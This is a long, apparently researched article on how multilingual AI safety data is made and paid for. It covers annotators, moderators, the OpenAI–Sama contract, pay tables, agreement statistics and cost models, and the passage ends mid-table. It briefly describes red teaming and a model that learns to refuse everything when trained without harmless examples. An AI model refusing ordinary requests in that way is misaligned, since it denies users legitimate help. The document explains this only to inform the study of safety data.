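# The economics and labor conditions behind multilingual safety data for AI systems

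## What is multilingual safety data, and who makes it?

Multilingual safety data consists of examples, labels and test questions, in more than one language, that developers use to train or test how an AI system handles harmful content and requests. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model first learns to continue text from an enormous amount of writing, and at that stage it may well write a scam letter if asked. Developers therefore train it further on examples of how it should answer. Many also run a guard model alongside the chatbot, a separate AI model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Social media companies run similar classifiers on their users' posts.

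Most of these methods were developed around English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and notes that most safety methods rely on large annotated datasets, which do not exist for most of the world's languages. Annotators, usually native speakers, have to write, label or check the missing examples.

### The main kinds of data

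Labelled toxic text is the simplest kind of multilingual safety data. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) contains Twitter posts in 15 African languages, each marked by native speakers as hateful, abusive or neutral. For hateful posts, they also marked the target, such as ethnicity, religion or gender. A classifier trained on enough of these labelled posts can label new ones. *ALTO* (2026) applies a finer scheme to online abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili. Annotators decide whether a post is gendered, then choose a broad category such as harassment and hate speech, then a narrower one such as derogation or animosity. A list of bad words cannot replace this work. Muhammad and colleagues point out that the Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

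Guard models are trained on chatbot prompts and answers instead of posts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and some generated by AI. The labels are safe, controversial and unsafe. The team wrote some prompts in similarly worded pairs, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. The model supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese makes up 26.6% of its training data and English 21.9%, while all those outside the 13 largest share 5.6%. Divided evenly among the remaining 106, that would be about 630 samples each. The real distribution is probably much less even, because the team translated its material into only 15 additional languages.

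To train the chatbot itself, developers pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. Without the harmless examples, the model can learn to refuse everything.

To produce comparison data, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), another AI model, GPT-4, did the picking. That project used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the model before this training. Well-known comparison datasets have relied heavily on English speakers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that all the annotators for a 2022 dataset from the AI company Anthropic lived in the United States. Recruiting abroad does not by itself fix this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) holds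 feedback from people living in 38 countries, yet 99% of its text is in English, because the instructions were in English and participants had to be fluent in it.

A red teamer deliberately tries to make the system produce harmful output so that developers can find and fix the fault. Each attempt may be a single prompt or a long conversation in which the red teamer tries one approach after another. Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language. The writers also marked every prompt as a "global" harm, which people anywhere would recognise, or a "local" one, which takes cultural or historical knowledge to recognise. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine school system has left out, and a reader who does not know this could miss much of what is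 wrong with the prompt. Local harms made up 49% of the Filipino prompts and 19% of the Arabic ones, but these shares reflect what a few writers chose to write about and are weak evidence of how common each sort of harm is among speakers.

Test sets contain questions that developers keep out of training and use to evaluate the finished system. Lemofouet and colleagues list several multilingual test sets, including XSafety, which has 28,000 items in 10 languages, and LinguaSafe, which mixes translated, adapted and natively written prompts in 12. They note that African languages have fewer such tests than the languages of other multilingual regions.

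### One item from start to finish

A single dataset can serve several of these purposes at once. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents one that covers ten African languages and English, and one of its Swahili items shows how it serves more than one purpose.

The item starts as a short scenario, drafted in English by an AI model, in which fraudsters pose as humanitarian organisations helping refugees in Goma, a city in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Three native speakers judge whether such scenarios are plausible and true to the place. The scenario yields both a lawful question, about the legal requirements for registering a non-governmental organisation in Goma, and a harmful request, for help defrauding donors who believe they are giving to refugees. Since both concern aid work in the same city, a classifier has to distinguish them by purpose rather than topic.

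Three annotators then label each prompt safe or unsafe. Together with the coordinator of the Swahili team, they also assign each prompt one of ten risk categories. Both prompts here, including the lawful question, are categorized as criminal activity and exploitation because they come from the same fraud scenario. Each prompt also gets an answer. The question is answered with a list of steps, beginning with the founding documents and the names of at least seven founders, while the request is refused on the grounds that false appeals exploit refugees and damage trust in real charities. Software translates everything into Swahili and people correct the result.

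Each finished record contains a scenario, two prompts, two answers and their labels, in two languages. Developers can train a guard model on the prompts and labels, or a chatbot on the prompts and answers. Azime and colleagues also used the prompts and answers to train a third program to recognise whether a chatbot has refused.

The paper lists the Swahili annotators under Kenya, but the scenario takes place in Congo. People speak Swahili in several countries, and a native speaker in one may not know how refugee aid or fraud works in another.

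### What makes a language less-resourced

A less-resourced language is one with little digital text, few labelled datasets and few language tools, however many people speak it. Researchers more often use the term "low-resource", but define it in different ways. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that published definitions draw on four aspects: political and financial history, human and digital resources, existing data and infrastructure, and how much say speakers have over the technology built for their language.

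Web text is the easiest of these to count. Azime and colleagues list the number of speakers for each of their ten languages and the amount of text each has in MADLAD-400, a large collection of web pages. The last column below is the ratio of the two.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Web text (MB) | Bytes per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 71–106 | 2,400 | 23–34 |
| Hausa | 77 | 630 | 8 |
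| Amharic | 57 | 509 | 9 |
| Shona | 11 | 266 | 24 |
| Zulu | 27 | 257 | 10 |
| Igbo | 31 | 251 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 46 | 239 | 5 |
| Oromo | 37 | 88 | 2 |
| Twi | 9 | 25 | 3 |
| Wolof | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Swahili has about 480 times as much text as Wolof, but at most about 21 times as many speakers. At the two ends of the table, languages with more speakers have more text. In the middle, the pattern nearly reverses. Among Shona, Zulu, Igbo, Yoruba and Oromo, Shona has the fewest speakers and the most text, while Oromo has more than three times as many speakers as Shona and a third as much text. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) attribute such mismatches to unequal early access to technology and money. They estimate that about 1,500 of some 7,000 languages have easily available data.

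A language with little raw text can still have safety data, though. AfriGuard has 1,975 prompts in Wolof and 1,962 in Swahili. Evidently, a funded team can make labelled data in a language with almost no web text, at least at this scale.

### Who does the work

The jobs are distinct, though they overlap. Annotators label, compare, write or correct the examples. A language lead is a native speaker who recruits, guides and checks the annotators for one language; the AfriGuard team calls this person a language coordinator. Red teamers write the attacks. Content moderators decide whether users' posts break a platform's rules, and may not think of themselves as making data.

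Content moderators often make safety data in the course of their work. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in 2024 that it uses every decision by its human reviewers to train its technology. Software removes the clear violations, and people review the posts that are severe, fast-spreading or hard to judge. Each of their decisions becomes a labelled example, which helps improve the software until it can handle more of the queue. The labels therefore follow the platform's rules, even when the moderator personally disagrees. A platform gets no labels of this sort in languages for which it has no moderators.

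Most moderators work for vendors, companies that supply annotators or moderators to an AI developer or platform under contract. In January 2022 Meta reported that its partner companies employed more than 15,000 reviewers, covering over 50 languages. The vendor Sama did both moderation and annotation. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (January 2023) reported that Sama employees in Kenya had labelled toxic text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, November 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets.

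Other people do similar tasks with no employer. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that some data workers have jobs at companies or call centres, while most work through online platforms such as Appen, Microworkers and Clickworker, which treat them as independent providers. The Pulitzer Center describes a woman in São Paulo who does work very close to a moderator's through Appen. During the floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, she marked information in Facebook posts as true or false, and the results went into an automated system for Meta. Workers on the project earn a small sum per task and have an hour to complete at least 40 items.

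Platforms of this kind have many workers in some languages and almost none in others. Muhammad and colleagues could not find annotators for African languages on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, two common research platforms, so they trained 3 to 11 native speakers per language themselves and appointed a lead for each language. Much of the published safety data in less-resourced languages comes from paid teams like these, which universities or research communities assemble for a single project. AfriGuard recruited 30 annotators and 10 language leads through an African AI community. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set in seven Southeast Asian languages, researchers hired 50 students from a leading university in the region and let them start only after a trial on ten samples. Fifteen spoke Thai and three spoke Filipino. With teams this small, one careless or unusually strict annotator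 can shift the labels for an entire language.

Volunteers are the last group. The best-documented case is Aya. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered and that their work yielded 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Contributors earned points (two for a new pair, up to three for correcting an existing one) and a place on a public leaderboard. Aya is general training data, not safety data in particular, so it shows what volunteers can produce but not whether they would work on hate speech in their free time. Contributors also supplied so much Wolof that the organisers included it, although it was not on their original list of languages.

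For much published data, nobody outside the project can tell which of these people made it or how well they knew the language. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from research papers on language technology, most of them unrelated to safety. The papers reported the source of the annotators for 90% of tasks, but their language proficiency for 24% and their training for 19%.

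### From several opinions to one label

Annotators disagree, but a training set normally needs one label per item. The usual solution is a majority vote, which gives each item the label that most of its annotators chose.

| Prompt | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
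| 4 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 5 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |

The last column doesn't show that the annotators all agreed on prompt 1 but were divided on prompt 3. Users of the dataset can see this only if its makers publish the individual votes, as the AfriHate team did. An even number of annotators can also tie. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), when four AfriHate annotators split two against two, the label "hate" took priority. A post that half the annotators found harmless could therefore enter the data as hate speech.

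Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators choose the same label. Three annotators form three pairs, so the five prompts give 15 pairs of votes, and 11 of those pairs match, or 73%. That sounds better than it is, since people who tossed coins would match half the time. Researchers therefore correct for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

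Here the score is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.47. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Agreement measures differ in how they estimate matches due to luck. Randolph's kappa, the version in AfriHate, assumes that a guessing annotator would use every label equally often. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the measure in *ALTO*, estimate chance from the labels that annotators actually used. The choice hardly matters for the table above, where Randolph's kappa is 0.47 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44. It matters more when harm is rare. If all three annotators call three of the prompts safe, and only one annotator says "unsafe" on each of the other two, the pairs still match 11 times out of 15 and Randolph's kappa stays at 0.47. Fleiss' kappa drops to −0.15, because people who say "safe" 13 times out of 15 would match 77% of the time by luck. Kunilovskaya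 and colleagues found the same effect in their own annotation, where raw agreement was high but alpha was low or even negative. A score of 0.6 may therefore mean quite different things in two datasets, and in neither does it prove the labels right, since three annotators can share a mistake.

Once the labels exist, researchers often score a classifier against them with F1, a number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) that combines the share of harmful items the classifier flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful. A classifier that flags 90 of 100 harmful prompts but flags 180 prompts in total scores 0.64, because half of the prompts it flags are harmless.

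## What are the workers paid?

Published pay for making safety data ranges from nothing to $24 an hour. Most of the figures come from brief mentions in the appendices of research papers. Pay under the best-documented commercial contract, between OpenAI and the vendor Sama, was near the bottom of that range. The texts that Sama labelled were probably in English, though TIME does not give their language. The contract is therefore evidence of what an AI developer paid for this work in Kenya, but it is weak evidence of what labels cost in a less-resourced language.

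### The OpenAI–Sama contract

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. TIME worked out the terms from hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four employees. About three dozen workers in Kenya, split into one team per subject, read and labelled tens of thousands of passages from OpenAI. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that would check ChatGPT's output and could also remove toxic text from later training data.

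OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior grade, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month. They also got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. Agents took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could earn up to $2 an hour.

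Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, each from about 100 to well over 1,000 words long. A Sama spokesperson disputed both the workload and the pay, saying that the target was 70 passages and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. The spokesperson declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and left pay to Sama.

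A worker has just over two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. At 250 words a minute, reading 250 passages of 1,000 words would take almost 17 hours, so anyone who met the higher target must have had mostly short passages or skimmed the long ones.

Whether the pay was low by Kenyan standards depends on the source. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so TIME compared the agents with receptionists in Nairobi, whose minimum was $1.52 an hour. By TIME's figures, agents took home less than that, although the comparison is slightly unfair to Sama if the receptionists' minimum is before tax. Sama's own range runs from slightly below that minimum to more than twice as much, so it doesn't show whether a typical agent earned more or less than a receptionist.

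The workers' reaction is some evidence for Sama's side. When the company ended the project eight months early, one worker told managers that the job had been a way to provide for their families. Most of the team moved to lower-paid work, and others lost their jobs. The contract was evidently better than their alternatives, though that is a low standard for judging it.

### The price of one passage

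At $12.50 an hour, OpenAI paid $112.50 for a nine-hour shift. Dividing that sum by the number of passages labeled in the shift gives what OpenAI paid per label, and dividing the worker's pay for the shift by the same number gives what the worker earned per label.

| | 250 passages (workers' upper figure) | 150 passages (workers' lower figure) | 70 passages (Sama's figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay assumed | $1.32–$2.00 | $1.32–$2.00 | $1.46–$3.74 |
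| OpenAI pays per passage | $0.45 | $0.75 | $1.61 |
| Worker gets per passage | $0.05–$0.07 | $0.08–$0.12 | $0.19–$0.48 |

The 12-cent figure is based on a quality analyst's pay. Agents, who did the labelling, got at most 9 cents, according to the workers' figures.

Workers received between 11% and 16% of the client's hourly fee by TIME's figures, and between 12% and 30% by Sama's. The dispute over workload greatly changes the price per passage but doesn't affect these shares.

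A separate payment allows a rough check on these prices. In February 2022, Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI in a pilot project. TIME found that OpenAI paid $787.50 for them, or about 56 cents each. Seven nine-hour shifts at $12.50 an hour cost exactly that much, so the pilot may well have run at the same rate, with 200 images to a shift.

The rest of the $12.50 was not all profit. Sama said the fee covered infrastructure as well as the salaries and benefits of the labellers, their quality analysts and their team leaders. A vendor also has to pay for counselling, recruitment, payroll taxes, sales staff and the hours when a team has nothing to label. Suppose five agents shared one analyst on $2 an hour and one team leader on $3.74. Those two would add $1.15 to the cost of each agent's hour, bringing combined take-home pay to about $2.50 and leaving $10 for everything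 else. TIME does not break down the remainder, so the profit could have been large or small.

It is also unclear how many hours Sama could bill. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 over the whole partnership. At $12.50 an hour, that buys about 12,000 hours, or some 37 shifts for each of three dozen workers, but the work ran from November 2021 to March 2022, a period with more than twice that many working days. Many of the workers may have joined late or spent part of their time on other projects. If Sama instead paid them for hours it could not bill, it received less than $12.50 for each hour it paid for, and the gap between fee and wage was narrower than it looks.

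Wages were a small enough part of the fee OpenAI paid that it could have raised them cheaply. Doubling an agent's take-home pay from $1.32 to $2.64 an hour would have raised the hourly fee from $12.50 to $13.82, or 11%, before any extra payroll tax. At 250 passages a shift, each label would have cost 50 cents instead of 45.

### What research projects pay

Universities and research institutes buy labels in much smaller batches. Some pay a single rate across a region. The students who worked on *SEA-SafeguardBench* and the 32 graduates who checked samples for *SEA-Guard* (2026), a guard model for Southeast Asia, received the same hourly wage. Both papers describe it as higher than usual. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) varied pay by each annotator's country, education and experience. Its 36 annotators labelled 240,000 Twitter posts, drawn at random from a single day, as hateful,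 offensive or neutral.

Local conditions also shaped pay in *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank project that recruited three annotators in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria to decide whether YouTube comments referred to gender and, if so, with what attitude. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), which scores how online texts treat the people and topics they mention, found four temporary workers with the help of a staffing agency.

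Other teams describe pay without giving an amount. The *ALTO* researchers gave money to civil society organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria, and those organisations' members and consultants did the annotation. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) relied instead on three volunteers, who each compared about 100 pairs of chatbot answers to check an AI judge against human opinion. The volunteers agreed to the work after being warned that they might see offensive text.

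| Project | Material | Stated pay |
|---|---|---|
| *SEA-SafeguardBench* | Safe and harmful prompts and answers | $18 an hour |
| *SEA-Guard* | Safe and harmful samples for a guard model | $18 an hour |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Random Twitter posts | $5–$24 an hour, net |
| *Directed Social Regard* | Potentially toxic online texts | $15 an hour |
| Koch and colleagues | YouTube comments, some abusive | Per day: about $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria, $10.47–$13.92 in Kenya |
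| Muhammad and colleagues | Hateful and abusive Twitter posts | More than the minimum wage |
| Azime and colleagues | Safe and harmful prompts | "International wage standards" |
| *ALTO* | Online abuse, much of it gendered | Part of a payment to the annotators' organisations |
| Yoon and colleagues | Chatbot answers to sensitive but harmless questions | Nothing |

These rates probably overstate what the field pays, because a team that pays badly has good reason not to publish the number. The vaguer descriptions could also mean almost any rate. In Nairobi in 2021, for example, $1.53 an hour was above the minimum wage for a receptionist.

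A good hourly rate may come with very few hours of work. Each *SEA-Guard* annotator had 100 samples to review per language. At two minutes a sample, each language would take a little over three hours and pay about $60. The four *Directed Social Regard* workers had roughly 20 hours a week for eight weeks, so each earned about $2,400. A Sama agent would have needed ten months to earn as much in basic salary and bonus, but the agent had a full-time job, while the four workers had to find something else after two months.

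Some teams cannot pay rates like these. Researchers interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) said that lack of money often left them relying on undergraduates to label hate speech, with no mental health support to offer the students. Teams may also spend part of a small budget before labelling begins. Researchers working on Tamil lost paid annotation time to checking by hand whether the text they had collected was in the right language, because the software for identifying languages was poor.

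### Does harmful material pay extra?

Economists would expect labelling harmful text to pay more than labelling harmless text. A compensating wage differential is the extra pay that an unpleasant or dangerous job must offer to attract people who could do a more pleasant one. In this case it would be the difference between what the same person earns for the two kinds of labelling, with hours, skill and location held equal. The theory assumes that workers know what the job involves and could find other work.

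Sama's explicit-content bonus, the clearest example in these sources, added about 41% to an agent's basic salary, and workers who moved to other projects lost it. Ignoring tax, $240 a month at $1.32 an hour is about 180 hours of work, so the bonus added roughly 39 cents an hour to a base of 94 cents. The premium was large in percentage terms, but the base wage was so low that the total was still less than a receptionist's minimum wage.

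The bonus probably didn't measure what the work was worth to the people doing it. Moderators on the OpenAI account say nobody adequately warned them how brutal some of the texts and images would be, in a complaint that the Guardian reported and *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* quotes. People who don't know what they will have to read can't set a price on reading it. They may also have few other employers to choose from, which would let a company fill unpleasant jobs without paying much more.

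Comparisons between projects are harder to interpret. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) paid bilingual speakers $10 to $50 an hour to transcribe ordinary conversations in 16 African languages and language varieties. *MPR-GUI* (2025), a multilingual test of how AI models read computer screens, paid workers an average of $15 an hour for work on inoffensive material. *Directed Social Regard* also paid $15 an hour, for work on text that might be toxic. Taken at face value, these rates show no premium for harmful material, and the best-paid transcribers earned more than twice as much as anyone in the table above.

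These figures can mislead, though, partly because an "hour" can mean different things. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection of harmless speech in Kenyan languages, lists 5,000 shillings ($38) an hour for transcribers. In speech work, an hour often means an hour of recorded audio, which takes much longer than an hour to transcribe. If it took five, the transcriber would earn $7.60 per hour of work. The AfriSwitch range could be ambiguous in the same way. Transcription may also require more skill than choosing between labels, and the workers in these projects lived in different countries.

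"Toxic" datasets also differ in how much harm they expose people to. Tonneau and colleagues found that on average only 0.7% of their random posts were hateful, or about 140 of the 20,000 posts that each annotator read. Posts that were offensive but not hateful were more common, but most were ordinary tweets. OpenAI's passages were chosen because they were about abuse and violence, so one would expect a much larger premium for reading them.

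A better comparison would look at what the same people were paid for both kinds of work, and two existing projects come close to allowing this. Several of the annotators whom Azime and colleagues thank for their work on AfriGuard also worked on *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset built from health documents, encyclopedia articles and news. The two projects had the same funders. AfrIFact's annotators had contracts that set out their pay, which the paper describes as fair without giving the amount. If both teams published their rates, readers could see whether annotators earned more for working on harmful prompts.

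A project can also make the work less unpleasant instead of paying extra for it. Azime and colleagues had an AI model draft their prompts partly to reduce how much sensitive material people had to handle. Muhammad and colleagues, like the SEA-Guard team, let annotators stop at any time. That option protects a student with other income much more than it protects someone who needs the job to pay rent.

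### Unpaid hours

The posted rate overstates earnings whenever part of the work goes unpaid. On platforms such as Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, workers have complained of unpaid training and of waiting for tasks to appear. The effect on pay is simple to calculate:

actual hourly pay = posted rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A worker who spends three unpaid hours on tests and two waiting, then works ten hours at $15 an hour, earns $150 for 15 hours, or $10 an hour.

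Training for this kind of annotation can be long. Tonneau and colleagues had each annotator label 100 practice posts, and repeated this until agreement within the group reached an alpha of 0.7. On a platform that pays only for finished production work, a slow group would do several of these rounds unpaid. The *SEA-SafeguardBench* team paid everyone for the trial round, including those who failed it.

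A piece rate, or pay per finished item, moves still more of the risk to the worker. *AfriVoices-KE* paid translators 10 shillings, or 8 cents, a sentence. At that rate, a translator has to finish 19 sentences an hour, about one every three minutes, to earn $1.52. Translators earn no more for difficult sentences and aren't paid for time spent looking up terms.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test built largely from exam questions, offered contributors either co-authorship or money. It paid $0.50 per question-and-answer pair in the first tier, 300 to 500 pairs, rising to $0.70 for 1,201 to 2,000. Beyond 2,000, it paid a flat $50 for each additional 1,000 pairs, or 5 cents a pair. Before bonuses, a contributor with 2,000 pairs would receive $1,400 and one with 3,000 would receive $1,450, an average of 48 cents a pair. The most productive contributors could therefore earn less per pair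 than those who delivered the minimum. Questions extracted by hand earned a 5-cent bonus, which is worth $3 an hour if each extraction takes a minute.

The questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* are harmless, but the same arithmetic applies to safety data. A passage takes longer to annotate if the annotator needs to stop and recover from it, and under a piece rate the annotator earns nothing extra for that time.

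### Pay by country and language

Pay for the same annotation task can differ severalfold between countries. In the project by Koch and colleagues, annotators in Kenya, Nigeria and India applied the same guidelines to 3,200 comments per country. The daily rate in Kenya was between 2.4 and 3.2 times the rate in India, and the rate in Nigeria was about twice the Indian rate. These daily rates can't be compared with the hourly rates above without knowing the length of the working day.

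We can learn little from these gaps between countries about how pay varies by language, because the comments from each country mixed English with several local languages and the annotators worked across the mixture. Tonneau and colleagues likewise attribute their range of $5 to $24 to country of residence, education and experience, and do not mention language. A speaker of a less-resourced language who lives in a rich country might earn near the top of such a scale, and someone who labels English in a poor country might earn near the bottom. *INCLUDE-2.0* instead listed one set of dollar prices for all its native-speaker contributors, although the same amount buys far more in some places than in others.

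One claim is that Telus, a Canadian vendor, paid content moderators in Barcelona different wages depending on the language they worked in. Differences in living costs or labor law could not explain such a gap within one city, but a shortage of speakers of some languages could. A company in Barcelona can easily hire Spanish speakers but may have to attract Danish or Hebrew speakers from abroad with higher pay. Testing the claim would require comparing the wages of moderators with equal seniority who handled similar posts in different languages.

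Scarcity can raise the price of data in a language without raising its speakers' pay. For some languages, including Maasai and Somali, *AfriVoices-KE* paid special recruiters 700 shillings for each participant who completed an hour of usable recordings. The speakers' listed rate was 2,000 shillings an hour for every language. For a participant who recorded one hour, the recruiter's fee therefore added 35% to the cost of the speech.

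## Why do some languages get so little safety data?

Wages are only one part of what a dataset costs. A simple model of the rest is:

cost per language = F + N × k × t × w

F is the fixed cost of recruiting annotators, writing guidelines, finding a language lead and setting up tools. N is the number of items, k the number of labels per item, t the hours per label and w the hourly wage. A project pays F in full even if it labels very little.

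### What one dataset costs

AfriGuard has about 2,000 prompts per language, each with three safe-or-unsafe labels. If each label takes one minute, the 6,000 labels for one language take 100 hours. They would cost $1,800 at the $18 an hour that *SEA-SafeguardBench* paid, or $200 at $2 an hour, the most that Sama's quality analysts earned on the OpenAI contract.

The same team also checked risk categories, translations and about 500 scenarios per language. The work for one language comes to 425 hours if each person's rating of a scenario took a minute, each choice of category, including the coordinator's, also took a minute, and each translated prompt and answer took five minutes to correct.

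| Work | Hours | At $18 an hour | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three safe-or-unsafe labels on 2,000 prompts | 100 | $1,800 | $200 |
| All of AfriGuard's checks for one language | 425 | $7,650 | $850 |
| Three labels on as many samples as Qwen3Guard has in English | 13,000 | $235,000 | $26,000 |

The last row estimates the cost of matching the English part of Qwen3Guard's material by hand, assuming about 260,000 samples. Alibaba probably spent much less, because AI generated some of the material.

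At AfriGuard's scale, wages are not much of an obstacle. Labelling 2,000 prompts in each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would cost $12.6 million at $18 an hour. The American defense research agency DARPA spent about twice that on LORELEI, a program that built translation and information-extraction software for less-resourced languages from 2015 to 2020. *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) puts the program's funding at $26 million, all of which went to large American universities and defense contractors. Money alone would not produce the safety data, because many of the 7,000 languages have nobody ready to do the labelling. At hundreds of thousands of items, wages start to matter, at least for a university, though an AI company could still afford $235,000 for a language it cared about.

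Fixed costs add more to the cost per label when a dataset is small. A full-time language lead works about 500 hours in three months. If the lead earns the same wage as the annotators, those hours cost as much as 30,000 labels, enough for 10,000 prompts with three labels each. AfriGuard has a fifth of that number per language. Lower wages would also reduce the cost of the lead, so the fixed-cost and wage explanations partly overlap.

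A team can spread its fixed costs over several datasets. *AfrIFact* covers the same ten languages as AfriGuard and had a team of the same size and structure. Once a project has found and trained people in a language, the next dataset in that language is cheaper than the first in a new language.

Existing datasets and annotators give researchers a reason to keep returning to the same languages. Azime and colleagues chose their ten languages partly because qualified annotators were available and earlier datasets covered them. Eight of the ten were already in AfriHate, though Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Languages from rich countries can be passed over for the same reason. Tonneau and colleagues considered only languages that already had a hate speech dataset in a public catalogue, so they left out Japanese, although it accounted for 20.9% of the tweets they could draw on.

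The number of speakers changes how these costs look to a funder. The $1,800 for labels comes to $17 to $25 per million Swahili speakers and $360 per million Wolof speakers. Adding $9,000 for a language lead raises these figures to $102 to $152 for Swahili and $2,160 for Wolof. The Wolof figure is only about a fifth of a cent per speaker, but it is 14 to 21 times the Swahili figure. For a language with 10,000 speakers, the same total would be more than a dollar per speaker.

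### Few annotators and few buyers

The model assumes a project can find people to hire at wage w, but often it can't. Because Muhammad and colleagues couldn't recruit through Mechanical Turk or Prolific, finding and training people became part of their fixed cost.

*The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014) is the best-known survey of this labor supply. Pavlick and colleagues offered paid work translating 10,000 words in each of 100 languages. Because anyone can claim to be fluent, they checked the translations and whether workers lived where people speak the language. They recommended 13 languages that combined many local workers with fast and accurate results. The list included Gujarati, Malayalam and Tagalog as well as French and Spanish. A language with little digital text can therefore still have plenty of workers on a platform, if the platform is popular where its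 speakers live. The AfriHate team's experience suggests that many African languages still lacked such a workforce in the 2020s.

Most safety work also requires more than fluency. Azime and colleagues looked for annotators with backgrounds in linguistics, annotation and translation, and all their annotators lived in the country concerned. *ALTO* recruited only women. It had just two main annotators for African French, one from Benin and one from Nigeria, although it estimates that 228 million people use that variety.

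When so few people work on a language, one event can stop the work. Peppin and colleagues report that the Aya project had 35 motivated Burmese volunteers at first, but they withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. The project's Armenian coordinator had to drop out because of a conflict in Armenia, and power cuts ended some volunteers' meetings early. Higher pay would not have solved these problems.

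Scarce workers should be able to ask for high wages, but this depends on how many employers want them. In a monopsony, buyers are so few that they can hold wages down. Economists measure this power by how many workers an employer loses when it cuts pay. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri estimated it for Mechanical Turk, using both a large set of posted tasks and experiments that had varied pay at random. They found an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that a 10% pay cut loses an employer only about 1% of its workers. In the standard theory, an employer that maximises profit then pays this share of what the work is worth to it:

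elasticity / (1 + elasticity) = 0.1 / 1.1 = 9%

Employers may not use all of this power, and many probably don't know they have it. Still, the result is surprising, because Mechanical Turk has many employers and workers can easily switch between them.

Few organizations buy labels in African languages. AfriHate, AfrIFact and AfriGuard all three received support from the Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre founded. An annotator who turns down one such project may wait a long time for another.

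Monopsony can reduce the amount of data as well as the pay. Suppose three annotators accept $5 an hour and a fourth will work only for $7. If everyone must get the same rate, hiring the fourth costs $7 plus a $2 raise for each of the others, or $13 an hour. A project that values an extra hour of labelling at $10 would hire only three, even though the fourth would do the work for $7.

It is hard to say how much monopsony matters in practice. The Mechanical Turk estimate may not apply to Hausa or Wolof annotators, since the platform has hardly any. A trained linguist in Dakar can also find work translating or teaching. Azime and colleagues say they paid more than the average daily wage in each country, which doesn't suggest they were pushing wages as low as they could. Since labels for a small dataset cost so little, monopsony explains low pay better than it explains missing data.

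### The cost of finding rare harms

AfriGuard's prompts are cheap partly because an AI model wrote half of them to be harmful. Someone who wants real posts has to find the harmful ones first. If a share p of posts is harmful, a project must read about H / p posts to collect H harmful ones, and the variable part of the cost becomes:

(H / p) × k × t × w

HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of tweets, provides values for p. The table shows the cost of collecting 1,000 hateful posts by random sampling, again assuming three labels per post, one minute per label and pay of $18 an hour.

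| Sample | Hateful share | Posts to read | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.0% | 100,000 | 5,000 | $90,000 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 333,000 | 16,700 | $300,000 |
| Kenya | 0.16% | 645,000 | 32,300 | $581,000 |

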